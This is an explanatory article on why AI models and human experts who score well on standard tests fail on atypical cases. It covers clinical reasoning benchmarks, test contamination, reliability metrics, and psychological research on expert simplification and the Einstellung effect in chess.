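# Why high test scores coexist with failures on unusual cases, in human experts and AI models

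## What an average score leaves out

Brittleness is good performance on typical cases combined with a sharp drop on cases that differ in an important way. Psychologists have studied related failures in people since the 1940s, and began studying them in experts some decades later. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers find such failures in models that score near the top of standard tests.

Suppose two patients take an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting, and both have become less alert than usual. If nothing else stands out about a patient like this, a doctor will normally order a CT scan of the head, because anticoagulants raise the risk of bleeding inside the skull. But one of the two has anencephaly, which in this example means having no brain at all. The scan is pointless for this patient because there is no brain to bleed, and the doctor should find out more before doing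 anything. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) uses this patient to illustrate a set of 100 questions on which the best AI models now do as well as physicians.

The scan is the default response, the answer or procedure that a familiar-looking problem prompts because it is usually right. Anencephaly is the decisive cue, the piece of information that rules out the default response when used correctly. The most noticeable features of a typical case point to the right answer, but in an atypical case they point to a wrong one, or the features that people usually rely on are missing. For example, a patient may be bleeding inside the skull without taking an anticoagulant or having had a fall.

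### Models and benchmarks

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, called its training data, and adjust billions of internal numbers when its predictions are wrong. Further training rewards answers that people prefer or that a checker can confirm. The model learns to associate drowsiness plus an anticoagulant with the need for a scan because they often appear together in its training data, without anyone writing in that rule. Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out extended working before answering. This uses more computing power per question, but gives the model more chance to bring in a fact like anencephaly before it settles on an answer.

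A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, usually summarized by a single number, the share of tasks a system gets right. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the best known, has thousands of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and leading models pass 90% on it. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, specialists with doctorates scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that models overtook the specialists within roughly a year, and lists alongside such results the tasks on which the same generation of systems did badly.

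The meaning of a 90% score depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. A medical benchmark could be a very good measure of how a system handles standard presentations but a poor measure of how it handles the patient with anencephaly.

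### What makes a case atypical

Whether a case is atypical depends on how its surface features relate to its correct answer, and this has to be decided before anyone attempts the case. If atypical cases were just the ones a system got wrong, every system that made a mistake would count as brittle.

A rare case can still be typical. If a disease affects one person in a million but leaves a mark on the skin that no other disease leaves, the case is typical because its most noticeable feature points to the diagnosis. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), who wrote the 100 questions, draw much the same distinction in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They say that tests on rare diseases probe unusual content, while their own questions probe unusual reasoning. Their questions happen to be both atypical and rare, and they concede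 that a doctor is unlikely to meet such cases in practice.

How difficult a case is also differs from how atypical it is. Most people can get a long calculation wrong even when they see immediately which method to use. The question about the patient with anencephaly is atypical, but it is easy for anyone who stops to think about what the word means. An atypical case also doesn't have to be new. An exam question with new numbers is usually typical, whereas an old trick question still suggests the wrong answer after its solution has been widely published, although a person or model may by then remember the solution.

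Engineers call an input adversarial if somebody designed it to make a system fail. Kim and colleagues wrote their questions to mislead, but misleading cases also arise without anyone planning them. A patient's symptoms can suggest the wrong disease, and a system that resists deliberate attacks may still misdiagnose that patient.

Missing knowledge can also cause errors that look like brittleness. A student who had never heard of anencephaly, for example, would order the scan for both patients. Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate. This makes ignorance a less likely explanation for an error but doesn't rule it out. A more direct check is to ask about the fact by itself, such as "Can a person without a brain have a brain bleed?"

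The other is random variation. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy alone cannot separate a system that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They work with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as databases and web browsers, and they measure the consistency of outcomes like this:

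C = (1/N) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here N is the number of tasks, pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task t, and the sum runs over all the tasks. Suppose two agents are both right 70% of the time. The first solves the same seven tasks out of ten on every run and always fails the other three. Each pₜ is then 1 or 0, so each squared term is 1 and C is 1. The second has a 70% chance of success on every task, so each squared term is (1.4 − 1)² and C is 0.16. A brittle agent resembles the first one, provided the three tasks it always fails are ones whose surface features mislead. Repeated runs help show which pattern an agent follows. Shidara and colleagues put each question to each model 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days between runs, so they could see whether a trap made a model fail consistently or only occasionally.

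Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness separately, as accuracy after a disturbance divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. The disturbances include rewording an instruction or reordering the fields of a database. These leave the correct action unchanged, whereas a decisive cue changes it, so a high robustness score is weak evidence that a system responds to such cues. A doctor who ordered a head scan for every drowsy patient would do so however the case was worded, but would also order a pointless scan for a patient with no brain.

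### The arithmetic

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 questions, 950 typical and 50 atypical. System A gets 98% of the typical questions and 30% of the atypical ones right, for a total of 946 correct answers (931 + 15). System B gets 94% and 80% right, for a total of 933 (893 + 40). A ranks higher, with 94.6% to B's 93.3%, even though it fails 70% of the atypical questions and B fails only 20%.

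The overall score is a weighted average. If q is the share of atypical cases in the mix, T a system's accuracy on typical cases and U its accuracy on atypical ones, then

overall score = (1 − q) × T + q × U

When q is 5%, the second term has little effect on the overall score. If A improved from 30% to 100% on atypical cases, its overall score would rise by only 3.5 points. A bigger problem is that systems with very different accuracy on atypical cases can get the same overall score. A system would score 94.6% on this benchmark if it got all 50 atypical questions wrong and 946 of the 950 typical ones right, but also if it got all 50 atypical questions right and 54 typical ones wrong.

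In the example, A's average score is 98 − 68q percent and B's is 94 − 14q percent, with q written as a fraction. The scores are equal when 54q = 4, so q is about 7.4%. In general, they are equal when q is A's lead on typical cases divided by the sum of that lead and B's lead on atypical cases, here 4 / (4 + 50).

| Share of atypical cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 94.0% |
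| 5% | 94.6% | 93.3% |
| 7.4% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 20% | 84.4% | 91.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 87.0% |

So a hospital that takes in ordinary patients and a referral center that takes in patients other hospitals could not diagnose might reasonably choose different systems from the same two sets of results. Each needs to know T and U separately and to estimate its own q, because the benchmark's q depends on which cases its makers happened to collect.

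When 5% of cases are atypical, A makes 54 errors per thousand cases and B makes 67, so A is the better choice if all errors do equal harm. But 35 of A's errors fall on atypical cases, compared with 10 of B's. Errors on atypical cases could do more harm, perhaps because people check routine-looking answers less. B becomes the better choice once an atypical error does a little over one and a half times as much harm as an ordinary one. An average success rate does not reflect differences in harm. As Rabanser and colleagues note, it counts a harmless formatting mistake and a deleted file as the same.

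### Four explanations for a disappointing system

Brittleness on atypical cases is one possible reason a system scores well and then disappoints in use. Four explanations come up repeatedly, and more than one can be true at once: the benchmark held too few atypical items, the system had seen the test items in training, it lacked some piece of knowledge, or it had the knowledge and did not apply it. The first two explain why the score overstated the system's ability, and the last two explain why the system then goes wrong. Margondai and colleagues add two more points: developers often grade their own systems, and a system that completes a task half the time is still far from the reliability that paid work requires.

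**A test may have too few atypical items**, as in the arithmetic above. Kim and colleagues argue that this is true in medicine, where both textbooks and question sets underrepresent unusual lines of reasoning, including the decision to wait and gather more information. If they are right, a model gets little practice on such cases in training and loses few marks for failing them in testing. This explanation is easy to check, because adding atypical items and reporting their scores separately should reveal a gap that the average hid.

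**Test items seen in training.** Most benchmarks are public, so a model trained on large parts of the internet may have seen the questions and answers in training. Researchers call this contamination. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. They flagged 13.8% of them because the search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They then had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions to refer to the main subject indirectly. Average accuracy across six older models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%.

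That drop suggests memorization, but there are other possible explanations. Indirect wording can make a question harder for anybody, and the only model whose score didn't drop was GPT-4o, which had written the new versions. Contamination also causes different errors from brittleness. A model that has memorized a question should fail when the wording changes but the answer stays the same, while a brittle model fails when a small change in wording reverses the answer. Contamination can hide brittleness, because a model can answer an unusual question from memory if the question and its solution have leaked.

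**Missing knowledge.** The expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules drawn from specialists in a narrow field, were well known to be brittle (Brachman and Levesque, 2022, *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*). They gave absurd answers, or none, when a problem lay just outside their expertise. (Cases well inside a specialist's field can also cause trouble, as the patient with anencephaly shows.) One explanation at the time was that the programs lacked facts too obvious for any specialist to mention. Doug Lenat's long-running Cyc project tried to supply these facts, including that people who die stay dead.

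Brachman and Levesque think that missing facts were part of the problem and that collecting them was worthwhile, but not enough, since no collection, however large, had produced a system with general common sense. When someone tells a colleague to use some common sense, the colleague usually knows the relevant fact already and needs to apply it at the right moment. Brachman and Levesque made the same criticism of systems trained on large amounts of data, though the systems they had in mind were much weaker than today's.

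**Some failures involve knowledge that the system has but does not apply.** It can state the relevant fact when asked, yet still answers as if it did not know it. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports that models failed in this way on four kinds of clinical inference, "even when they possess the relevant background knowledge." The failures were systematic, which is evidence against chance as the cause. They can also arise at different points in the reasoning. *MedEinst* (2026), a benchmark built around misleading diagnoses, separates errors in which the model's written working never mentions the key evidence from errors in which the working mentions it but the model still gives the most likely diagnosis.

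It is less certain whether these failures are built into language models. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* attributes them to the models' architecture and concludes that making the models larger will not be enough to fix them. But Shidara and colleagues tested models on the questions Kim and colleagues wrote, and found that those with a strong reasoning mode avoided the traps more often than those with a weak one or none. The two papers used different tasks, and reasoning models differ from the others in their training as well as in how much they write before answering. Still, the comparison suggests that at least some of the failures are not inherent to the technology.

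## Theories of why expertise simplifies

People, too, can know a fact and fail to use it when a case depends on it. Several psychological theories attribute this to simplification. People learn a field partly by leaving things out, and what they leave out sometimes matters. Researchers disagree about whether simplifying is a weakness in how experts think or a large part of what makes them good, so they make different predictions about atypical cases.

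### The reductive tendency

In the 1980s, psychologists and medical educators in Illinois studied how medical students learn difficult science. Spiro, Coulson and colleagues (1988), in *Cognitive Flexibility Theory*, report that many students held the same misconceptions even after their courses had covered the correct account. Most of these misconceptions oversimplified the material. The group called this habit of reducing complexity the reductive bias, and later papers call it the reductive tendency.

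The group was mainly interested in what it called ill-structured domains, where a typical case involves many interacting concepts that combine differently even in cases that go by the same name. Much of medicine is like this, since two patients with the same diagnosis may differ in their other illnesses and need different treatment. A domain can be complex without being ill-structured. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1992), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Application*, give the example of the Old Executive Office Building next to the White House, whose facade is very complex but regular, so someone who has studied one stretch can guess what the rest looks like. In an ill-structured domain, such guesses often fail.

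Teachers usually introduce a subject with clean examples, separate chapters and tests of recall. Spiro and colleagues accept that this suits simple subjects and students who will go no further. But they think it harms later learning in two ways. Students hold on to the first simple model and filter new material through it, so they lose details that don't fit. They also carry the habit of simplifying into advanced work. Teachers, textbook authors and examiners have reasons to simplify, because simple material is easier to teach, write up and grade.

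Exams may not reveal the problem. In one of the group's studies, students who had just finished a course on the heart and circulation were tested on their memory of the material, their deeper understanding of it and their ability to apply the concepts to patients. Memory scores did not correlate positively with scores on either of the other two tests.

Spiro and colleagues list seven forms of the bias. The first is the most general and overlaps with most of the rest. Here they are, with examples drawn mainly from the group's own work:

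1. Treating irregular or changing things as regular or fixed. Students equated the flow of blood, which is a rate, with its volume.
2. Relying on a single representation. Students thought of blood vessels as household pipes. They knew that vessels are flexible, but overlooked the ways in which flexible vessels and a pulsing heart affect resistance to flow.
3. Relying too much on general principles and too little on how actual cases go. A junior doctor might rule out an infection because infections cause fever, forgetting earlier elderly patients who had infections without one.
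4. Learning a concept without learning how it applies in different contexts. Some students thought of vascular resistance as a property of small blood vessels only, and so would not consider it elsewhere.
5. Relying on ready-made procedures. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2016), in *Can We Trust Best Practices?*, describe a patient with both severe asthma and diabetes. The asthma calls for steroids, but steroids raise blood glucose, so a doctor cannot follow either protocol alone.
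6. Keeping connected knowledge in separate compartments. Textbooks cover heart failure and the heart's growth under strain in different sections, and students then fail to use one topic when thinking about the other.
7. Passively accepting somebody else's way of organizing the material. A history student who meets existentialism in a chapter on irrationality may never consider it as an example of alienation.

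### The rowing crew

The group's most detailed example is about how muscles contract. A muscle fiber contains long rows of tiny units called sarcomeres. Inside each one, filaments of the protein myosin have arms that grip neighboring filaments of another protein, actin. The arms pull, let go and grip again further along, which draws the actin toward the middle and shortens the sarcomere.

Teachers often compare the arms on muscle filaments to the oars of a rowing crew. The comparison conveys that there are many arms and that they move back and forth, but it wrongly suggests that they move in unison and could get tangled. Most importantly, it leaves out activation, the chemical process that determines how many arms pull at a given moment. A muscle's force depends on both activation and how well the filaments overlap, and a student who pictures oars will tend to think only about overlap.

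This picture contributes to a mistaken explanation of heart failure, in which the heart weakens because it has grown too big. Stretching supposedly pulls the filaments apart, so the arms have less to grip. Spiro and colleagues break the mistake down into four beliefs:

- Overlap explains the force of a skeletal muscle fiber at every length. In fact it does so at medium and long lengths, but at short lengths the force falls because activation does.
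- Heart muscle behaves like skeletal muscle. In fact heart fibers suffer damage or break before they reach most of the lengths at which a skeletal fiber would lose force.
- The whole heart behaves like a single fiber. In fact the surrounding tissue limits how far fibers can stretch, and a growing heart adds sarcomeres, which brings each one back to a more normal length.
- An enlarged heart is therefore weak because its fibers are overstretched.

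According to the physiology the group relied on, a failing heart is weak because its muscle isn't properly activated, and it enlarges as a result of failing. But 18 of 28 medical students gave the overstretching explanation, alone or mixed with others. They had recently finished the relevant part of their course, and their main textbook gave the correct account. Seven of the 14 first-year students and 11 of the 14 second-year students made the mistake. The samples are too small to show that the mistake becomes more common with training, but there is no sign that an extra year removed it.

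A question about the cause of heart failure is an atypical case for these students. The most noticeable sign, the enlarged heart, suggests overstretching, an explanation that works for the skeletal muscle they studied first.

This evidence comes from medical students at what the group itself described as the stage between introductory learning and practiced expertise. The group did find the same explanation in an interview with an established cardiovascular physician and in a cardiology textbook, and reports hearing it from some other physicians. These examples show that the mistake can persist into practice, but not how often it does. The 64% isn't a typical error rate for students either, because the researchers chose concepts that medical teachers had nominated as important and difficult. Long interviews about one concept can show how the parts of a misconception support each other, but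 they do not measure how much performance drops from typical to atypical cases.

### Knowledge shields

Surprisingly, the mistake survived a textbook that contradicted it. The group attributes this partly to the way the four beliefs support one another. A student who thinks that heart muscle is like skeletal muscle will more easily believe that a large heart loses force, and vice versa. If a student corrects only one belief, the others can lead them back to it.

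The other part is that students can hold on to a mistaken model despite contrary evidence. They may not notice the conflict. If they do, they may reinterpret the evidence to fit, or adjust their model slightly when they need to replace it. Feltovich, Coulson and Spiro called these ways of explaining away evidence "knowledge shields". For example, a student who thinks overstretching causes heart failure might read that failing heart muscle has a chemical defect, and decide that overstretching caused the defect.

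If experts commonly use shields to explain away conflicting evidence, some will fail on atypical cases even though they have seen the decisive cue. Pointing out the cue may not help much, since they already have an explanation for it. Some of the AI models' errors on the MedEinst benchmark look similar.

Feltovich, Hoffman and colleagues (2004) widened the theory in *Keeping it too simple*. They treat the reductive tendency as a necessary consequence of learning, because anyone's knowledge of a field is incomplete at any given time and so simplifies it to some extent. This applies to students, practiced experts, and the engineers who design computer systems for experts. An engineer may assume, for instance, that a design principle that worked in one hospital will have the same effects in another. Feltovich and colleagues expect engineers to use knowledge shields when evidence suggests that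 their understanding is too simple.

That expectation about designers is their assumption, and it has much less evidence than the findings about students. The wider theory also predicts less, because if everyone's knowledge is always simplified, that tendency alone can't explain why an expert handles one atypical case well and fails on another. Predicting that requires knowing which simplification the expert has made and whether the case depends on what it omits, as the Illinois group did for heart failure.

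### Recognition as the source of skill

Other researchers began with what experts do well. *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, stresses that experts' extensive knowledge affects what they notice and how they interpret it. The theory of recognition-primed decisions, which Gary Klein and colleagues introduced in 1986, applies a similar idea to decisions made under pressure. An experienced person recognizes a familiar kind of situation and thinks of a suitable action, usually without needing to list and compare options.

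The reliability of this kind of recognition depends on the experience behind it. Klein, Woods and colleagues say that intuition deserves trust if the environment is reasonably stable and the person has had the chance to learn from feedback. Chess meets both conditions well, while picking stocks does not. Medicine falls in between, because doctors may never learn what happened to a patient they referred to a specialist, and they get plenty of feedback on common conditions but little on rare ones.

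Recognition can also take into account context that simple rules ignore. Klein, Woods and colleagues describe a patient with low blood pressure, a fast heartbeat, rapid breathing and low blood oxygen. These readings could mean a severe infection, heart failure or a flare-up of lung disease, among other things. A skilled doctor sorts through the possibilities partly by considering who the patient is, perhaps a newborn or an 85-year-old woman with diabetes and a cough.

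Helm, McCormick and Reyna write in *Expert Decision making* that researchers in this tradition expect experts who don't recognize a situation to gather more information and build a story that makes sense of it. Cases that look familiar but aren't are therefore more dangerous than cases that look strange, because the expert has no obvious reason to look for more information. In garden-path cases, for example, the early evidence suggests one problem, and subtler evidence that arrives later reveals another. Building a story may not help either, if the story explains away the evidence that doesn't fit. Such a story would be hard to distinguish from a knowledge shield.

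Helm and colleagues object that the theory rests mainly on anecdotal observations of people at work. These observations can help show how experts make decisions in realistic conditions, but they are weaker evidence about errors because an observer often can't tell what the expert would have done if one detail had been different.

### Simplification as a strength

Helm and colleagues favor fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna developed with Charles Brainerd. It holds that people store the same information both as a verbatim memory, which keeps the exact words or numbers, and as a gist memory, which keeps the essential meaning. For example, most people would consider a 20% chance of snow a low risk but a 20% chance of dying in surgery a high one, even though the number is the same. As people gain experience in a field and learn why some things lead to others, they rely more on gist, and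 the gist they rely on becomes simpler.

There is some good evidence that experts simplify in this way and do better than less experienced people. Cardiologists diagnosed chest pain more accurately than general physicians while using less information. They also made cruder decisions, mostly sending patients either home or to intensive care, whereas the general physicians used a wider range of options.

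A study of emergency medical technicians bears more directly on atypical cases. The researchers wrote descriptions of patients so that the official guidelines recommended the right care for some and the wrong care for others. When the guidelines were right, more experienced technicians did better than novices. When the guidelines were wrong, the experienced technicians broke them more often than novices did and gave better care. They would have lost marks for this on a test that used the guidelines as its answer key.

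Fuzzy-trace theory also predicts that experts will sometimes be more biased than novices, and much of the evidence comes from framing problems. In one such problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One program will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain option. When that option is described as 400 people dying, most people prefer to gamble. According to the theory, people reduce the numbers to "some" and "none." They choose the certain option in the first version because saving some people is better than saving none, and they gamble in the second because a chance that nobody dies is better than some people dying for certain.

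In a 2014 experiment by Reyna and colleagues, US intelligence agents switched between options more often than college students when the wording changed. They were also more confident in their answers. The difference between the agents and older adults outside the agencies was smaller and only marginal. An earlier study gave twelve clinical problems to doctors, residents and medical students. The wording influenced the doctors and residents but had no significant effect on the students. These results are hard to explain if bias comes from too little knowledge or too little careful thought.

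Framing effects are only indirect evidence about brittleness, because changing the frame, like rewording a question in a robustness test, doesn't change the right answer. Someone could be very sensitive to wording and still notice that a patient has no brain, which completely changes the gist of the case.

A study of airport customs officers shows more directly how a useful simplification might fail. Officers and novices saw pairs of invented passengers and chose which was more likely to be smuggling drugs. Each profile gave eight cues, such as gender, walking speed and amount of luggage. Novices tended to weigh several cues together, while officers tended to rely only on the most important cue that differed between the two passengers. Nearly all the officers ranked the flight's origin as the most important cue. Helm and colleagues take this as a sign of better judgment, partly because the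 officers' rankings of the cues were closer than the novices' to those of the airport's most successful officer.

But a smuggler may arrive from a low-risk country and show every other warning sign, while an innocent passenger comes from a high-risk country and shows none. An officer who stops at the first cue will then choose the wrong person, and a novice who considers all eight may choose the right one. The study did not test this, and such pairs may be rare enough for the officers' method to be better overall.

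### Routine and adaptive experts

In 1986, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki proposed a distinction between routine and adaptive experts. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, but have only modest skill with new kinds of problem. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones. A cook who has made one dish a thousand times may make it perfectly but be stuck when an ingredient is missing, unless they know what the ingredient was for and can find a substitute.

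Hatano and Inagaki thought that people are more likely to become adaptive experts if their work varies widely, if they can experiment without much risk, and if the people around them value understanding. On this view, years of practice are a poor guide to how well someone will handle an atypical case. But the distinction between adaptive and routine experts is useful only if researchers can classify people before seeing how they handle atypical cases. Calling people routine experts because they failed on those cases doesn't explain the failure. Researchers could ask experts why each step of a procedure is there, then test whether those who can answer do better when a step no longer applies.

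### How the predictions differ

Under all of these theories, experts can do very well on typical cases and badly on some atypical ones. The theories differ on which atypical cases should cause trouble and what would help.

| Theory | Atypical cases most likely to cause errors | What should reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reductive tendency | Those that depend on something the expert's simple model leaves out | Varied cases and more than one way of representing them |
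| Recognition-primed decisions | Those that look familiar | Experience with good feedback, including on rare cases |
| Fuzzy-trace theory | Those whose wording or context suggests the wrong overall meaning | Understanding why cues lead to outcomes |
| Routine and adaptive expertise | Those in which a learned procedure no longer works, for routine experts | Varied work, room to experiment and attention to reasons |

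A researcher could separate some of these predictions by pointing out the decisive cue to experts who had given a wrong answer. If they failed because a familiar pattern kept them from looking further, most should correct themselves once they saw the cue. If they were using knowledge shields, many would explain it away. Another test would be to give the same cases to novices. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that experts will do worse than novices on some tasks in which gist misleads, while the theory of recognition-primed decisions gives no particular reason to expect this unless the experts' experience has taught them the wrong pattern. (Experiments on chess players and on experts facing changed rules bear on these questions.)

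More than one theory can fit the same case. The customs officers' method, for example, is at once a recognized pattern, a simple gist and a reduction of eight cues to one. It works well when the omitted cues rarely change the answer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often they change it, which depends on the field as well as on the expert.

### Teaching with many cases and several analogies

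The Illinois group proposed cognitive flexibility theory as a remedy for the reductive tendency. The group recommends that students past the introductory stage study many varied cases and return to the same case several times from different points of view. It also recommends that teachers point out exceptions and connections between topics. This is meant to help students build an understanding of each new case from many small pieces of knowledge, because no single ready-made model fits every case.

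Telling students about the limits of an analogy for muscle was often not enough, because many kept the analogy and forgot the warning. Spiro and colleagues therefore suggest adding further analogies, each chosen to correct a fault in the earlier ones. Two crews facing each other in one boat show that the pull is toward the middle. A turnbuckle, a threaded fitting that draws two rods together, shows that a unit can shorten while its parts stay the same length. A woven finger trap, which tightens when someone pulls on it, shows why a fiber can stretch only so far. A galley where someone decides which rowers pull on each stroke shows that the arms in a muscle don't all pull at once.

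The group tested the wider teaching method with texts about the twentieth century, randomly assigning high school students to one of two versions with comparable content. One version placed each example, such as mass production or Freud's theory of the unconscious, under one of three chapter headings, and students read it in the same order three times. The other had no such headings and presented the examples in pairs, with a commentary on how they were connected. The pairs changed with each reading.

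Students remembered what they had read better with the conventional text. Their scores on the memory test improved by 83.4% over the pretest, compared with 41.9% for the changing pairs. The changing pairs did better on a transfer test, which measured how well students remembered the gist of new quotations about the twentieth century. Scores on that test improved by 129% for the changing pairs and 28% for the conventional text. A school that used only the memory test would have chosen the method that did worse on new material.

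The percentages make this finding look more settled than it is. They measure improvement over a pretest, so a group with a low starting score can show a large gain from a small change. Spiro and colleagues found the same trend in several similar experiments, but the differences were often small. They suggest that short experiments understate the benefit, because students need to build up enough connected knowledge before the method helps. That is plausible, but confirming it would take longer studies. The method also takes more of students' and teachers' time at the start.

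The group also reports better transfer from a computer program based on the theory than from a more conventional program with the same content. Both results come from the group that developed the theory. Remembering the gist of a new quotation is also very different from noticing that a patient who looks routine needs different treatment. These experiments therefore modestly support varied teaching but provide very little evidence that it prevents brittleness in experts.

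## Experiments in which experts' habits mislead them

Researchers can study brittleness by giving people a habit, or choosing people who already have one, and then setting a problem on which the habit works poorly. The psychologist Abraham Luchins did this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In one, three jars hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts, and the task is to measure out 100. The solver fills the 127-quart jar, then uses it to fill the 21-quart jar once and the 3-quart jar twice, which leaves 100 quarts. If the jars are A, B and C, the method is B − A − 2C.

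Luchins gave people five problems that could all be solved by the same method. He followed them with two "critical" problems, such as measuring 20 quarts with jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts. The method still works (fill the 49-quart jar, then pour off 23 quarts once and 3 quarts twice), but it is easier to fill the 23-quart jar and pour off 3. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80% of the participants kept using the long method. Another problem asked for 25 quarts from jars of 28, 76 and 3. The long method gives 42, and only the short one (28 − 3) works. On this problem, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not practiced the long method first.

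Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. A familiar solution comes to mind and keeps people from finding a better or correct one. Only the 25-quart problem is strictly an atypical case, because the default response to it is wrong. On the critical problems the default response works but is slow, so solvers have no sign that they should look for another.

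### Chess masters and a familiar checkmate

Solving five puzzles doesn't make someone an expert, so psychologists turned to chess players. Strong players all know the smothered mate, in which a player sacrifices the queen to force an enemy piece onto the enemy king's escape square. In 1990, Pertti Saariluoma gave 12 players four problems that could be solved this way, then a fifth that also had two shorter solutions. Ten players missed both. But Saariluoma didn't check whether they could have found the shorter solutions without the distraction, and he had asked them to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which discouraged them from looking further.

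Bilalić and colleagues designed a better test. They left out the practice problems, so any habit the players showed came from their years of chess. The main position allowed a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar checkmate in three. In the control position, one black bishop stood on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the three-move solution. The researchers asked players to find the shortest win and set no time limit.

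The study had 34 experts, from candidate masters to grandmasters, and 24 weaker players. Chess ratings average about 1500 with a standard deviation of about 200, so even the candidate masters were about three standard deviations above average, which on a bell curve is better than 99.8% of rated players. The experts saw the main position first, and those who missed the three-move solution then saw the control position. The weaker players saw only the control position.

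| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the three-move mate in the main position | Found it in the control position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not shown |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not shown | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not shown | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not shown | 0% |

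To measure the effect, the researchers matched each group of distracted experts with weaker players who did about as well without the distraction. International masters matched Class A players, masters matched Class B players, and candidate masters matched Class C players. The two groups in each pair are three standard deviations apart in skill, a gap at which the weaker player would normally have no chance of winning a game.

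The matches are rough, since the 18% is two of 11 masters and the 13% is one of eight Class B players. Two groups that both score zero might also differ a lot in how close they came to the solution. But a second experiment found a similar gap with 36 new experts and four positions of a kind more common in ordinary games. The researchers asked for the best move within five minutes. International masters and grandmasters together found it 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. On the control versions, Class A, B and C players scored 91%, 66% and 47%.

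Other strong players did not expect such a large effect. Nine of the 11 masters missed the shorter solution to the first problem, but when the researchers showed both solutions to 12 experts, one said, "No Master would miss [the shorter solution] in this position." The experts guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

### Why stronger players did better

In the same experiments, the effect shrank as skill increased. In the first, each drop of 100 rating points divided the odds of finding the shorter mate by 3.67. The estimated chance of finding it was 64% for an average grandmaster (odds of about 1.8 to 1), roughly 32% for an international master rated 100 points lower (about 0.48 to 1), and 1% for a candidate master rated 400 points below the grandmaster. In the second experiment, the odds fell by a factor of only 1.82 per 100 points.

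Bilalić and colleagues also gave the main position to several players below candidate master, and none found the shorter mate. These players' weaker habits did not help them, which counts against the idea that experts do worse than novices whenever a familiar pattern misleads.

Motivation doesn't explain the difference between experts either. In the first experiment, all of them noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who found it typically took 7 to 10 seconds, and the others gave up after 8 or 9. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the best players have stored the rarer pattern more securely in memory, so it comes to mind in those few seconds. In the second experiment, some strong players saw the best move immediately, without first noticing the familiar one.

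Whether a player seems flexible also depends partly on how hard the better solution is to find. In the second experiment, every expert solved a fifth, easier problem despite the familiar alternative, while fewer than half of the Class C players did.

In a third experiment, the researchers gave 12 specialists in one line of opening play three similar positions. In the first position, a well-known pawn advance is the right plan. In the second, a bishop stands on a different square and the advance is a mistake, as all the players knew. The third position keeps the bishop on that square but also moves a knight, which makes the advance right again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but none of the other seven players did. Most of the players considered the advance, but many rejected it because of the bishop. They had learned an exception to a rule, and they applied the exception by default.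 Teaching students more exceptions, as the Illinois group recommends, could lead to the same mistake if the students don't also learn why each exception holds.

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that "the way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more." Their results fit this conclusion, but the researchers compared different people at one point in time. Grandmasters may have been unusual from the start, so the experiments can't show that a candidate master who practiced more would escape the effect.

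### Where players look

In an eye-tracking study by Bilalić's group, chess experts who missed a better move reported looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar solution. Sheridan and Reingold followed this up with 17 experts and 17 novices in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2013). The novices were active club players without a rating.

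Each of the four test positions seemed to offer a familiar checkmate in one corner of the board, but a defending piece prevented it, and the best move was elsewhere. The familiar move was a blunder in three of the positions and good, but not the best, in the fourth.

When the familiar move was good, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. These players kept looking at that corner until they answered. The nine experts who found a best move looked at the corner early and then gradually looked away. They also glanced back at it more often, but briefly, perhaps because some of them were planning how the better move would help their pieces there.

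These eye movements fit the idea that a familiar solution holds a player's attention and keeps them from noticing alternatives. But a player may also keep looking at a move to check it after choosing it, in which case the choice caused the looking. Interviews suggest that some players were also mistaken about the familiar move itself. Two of the eight experts and four of the eight novices who chose it had not ruled out that it led to checkmate.

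When the familiar move was a blunder, no expert chose it and most novices avoided it. Both groups gradually looked away from the corner. Sheridan and Reingold think that seeing the move fail gave players a reason to search further, whereas a good move made the problem look solved. They suggest that radiologists who find one abnormality on a scan might miss another for a similar reason, though researchers disagree about the causes of those errors.

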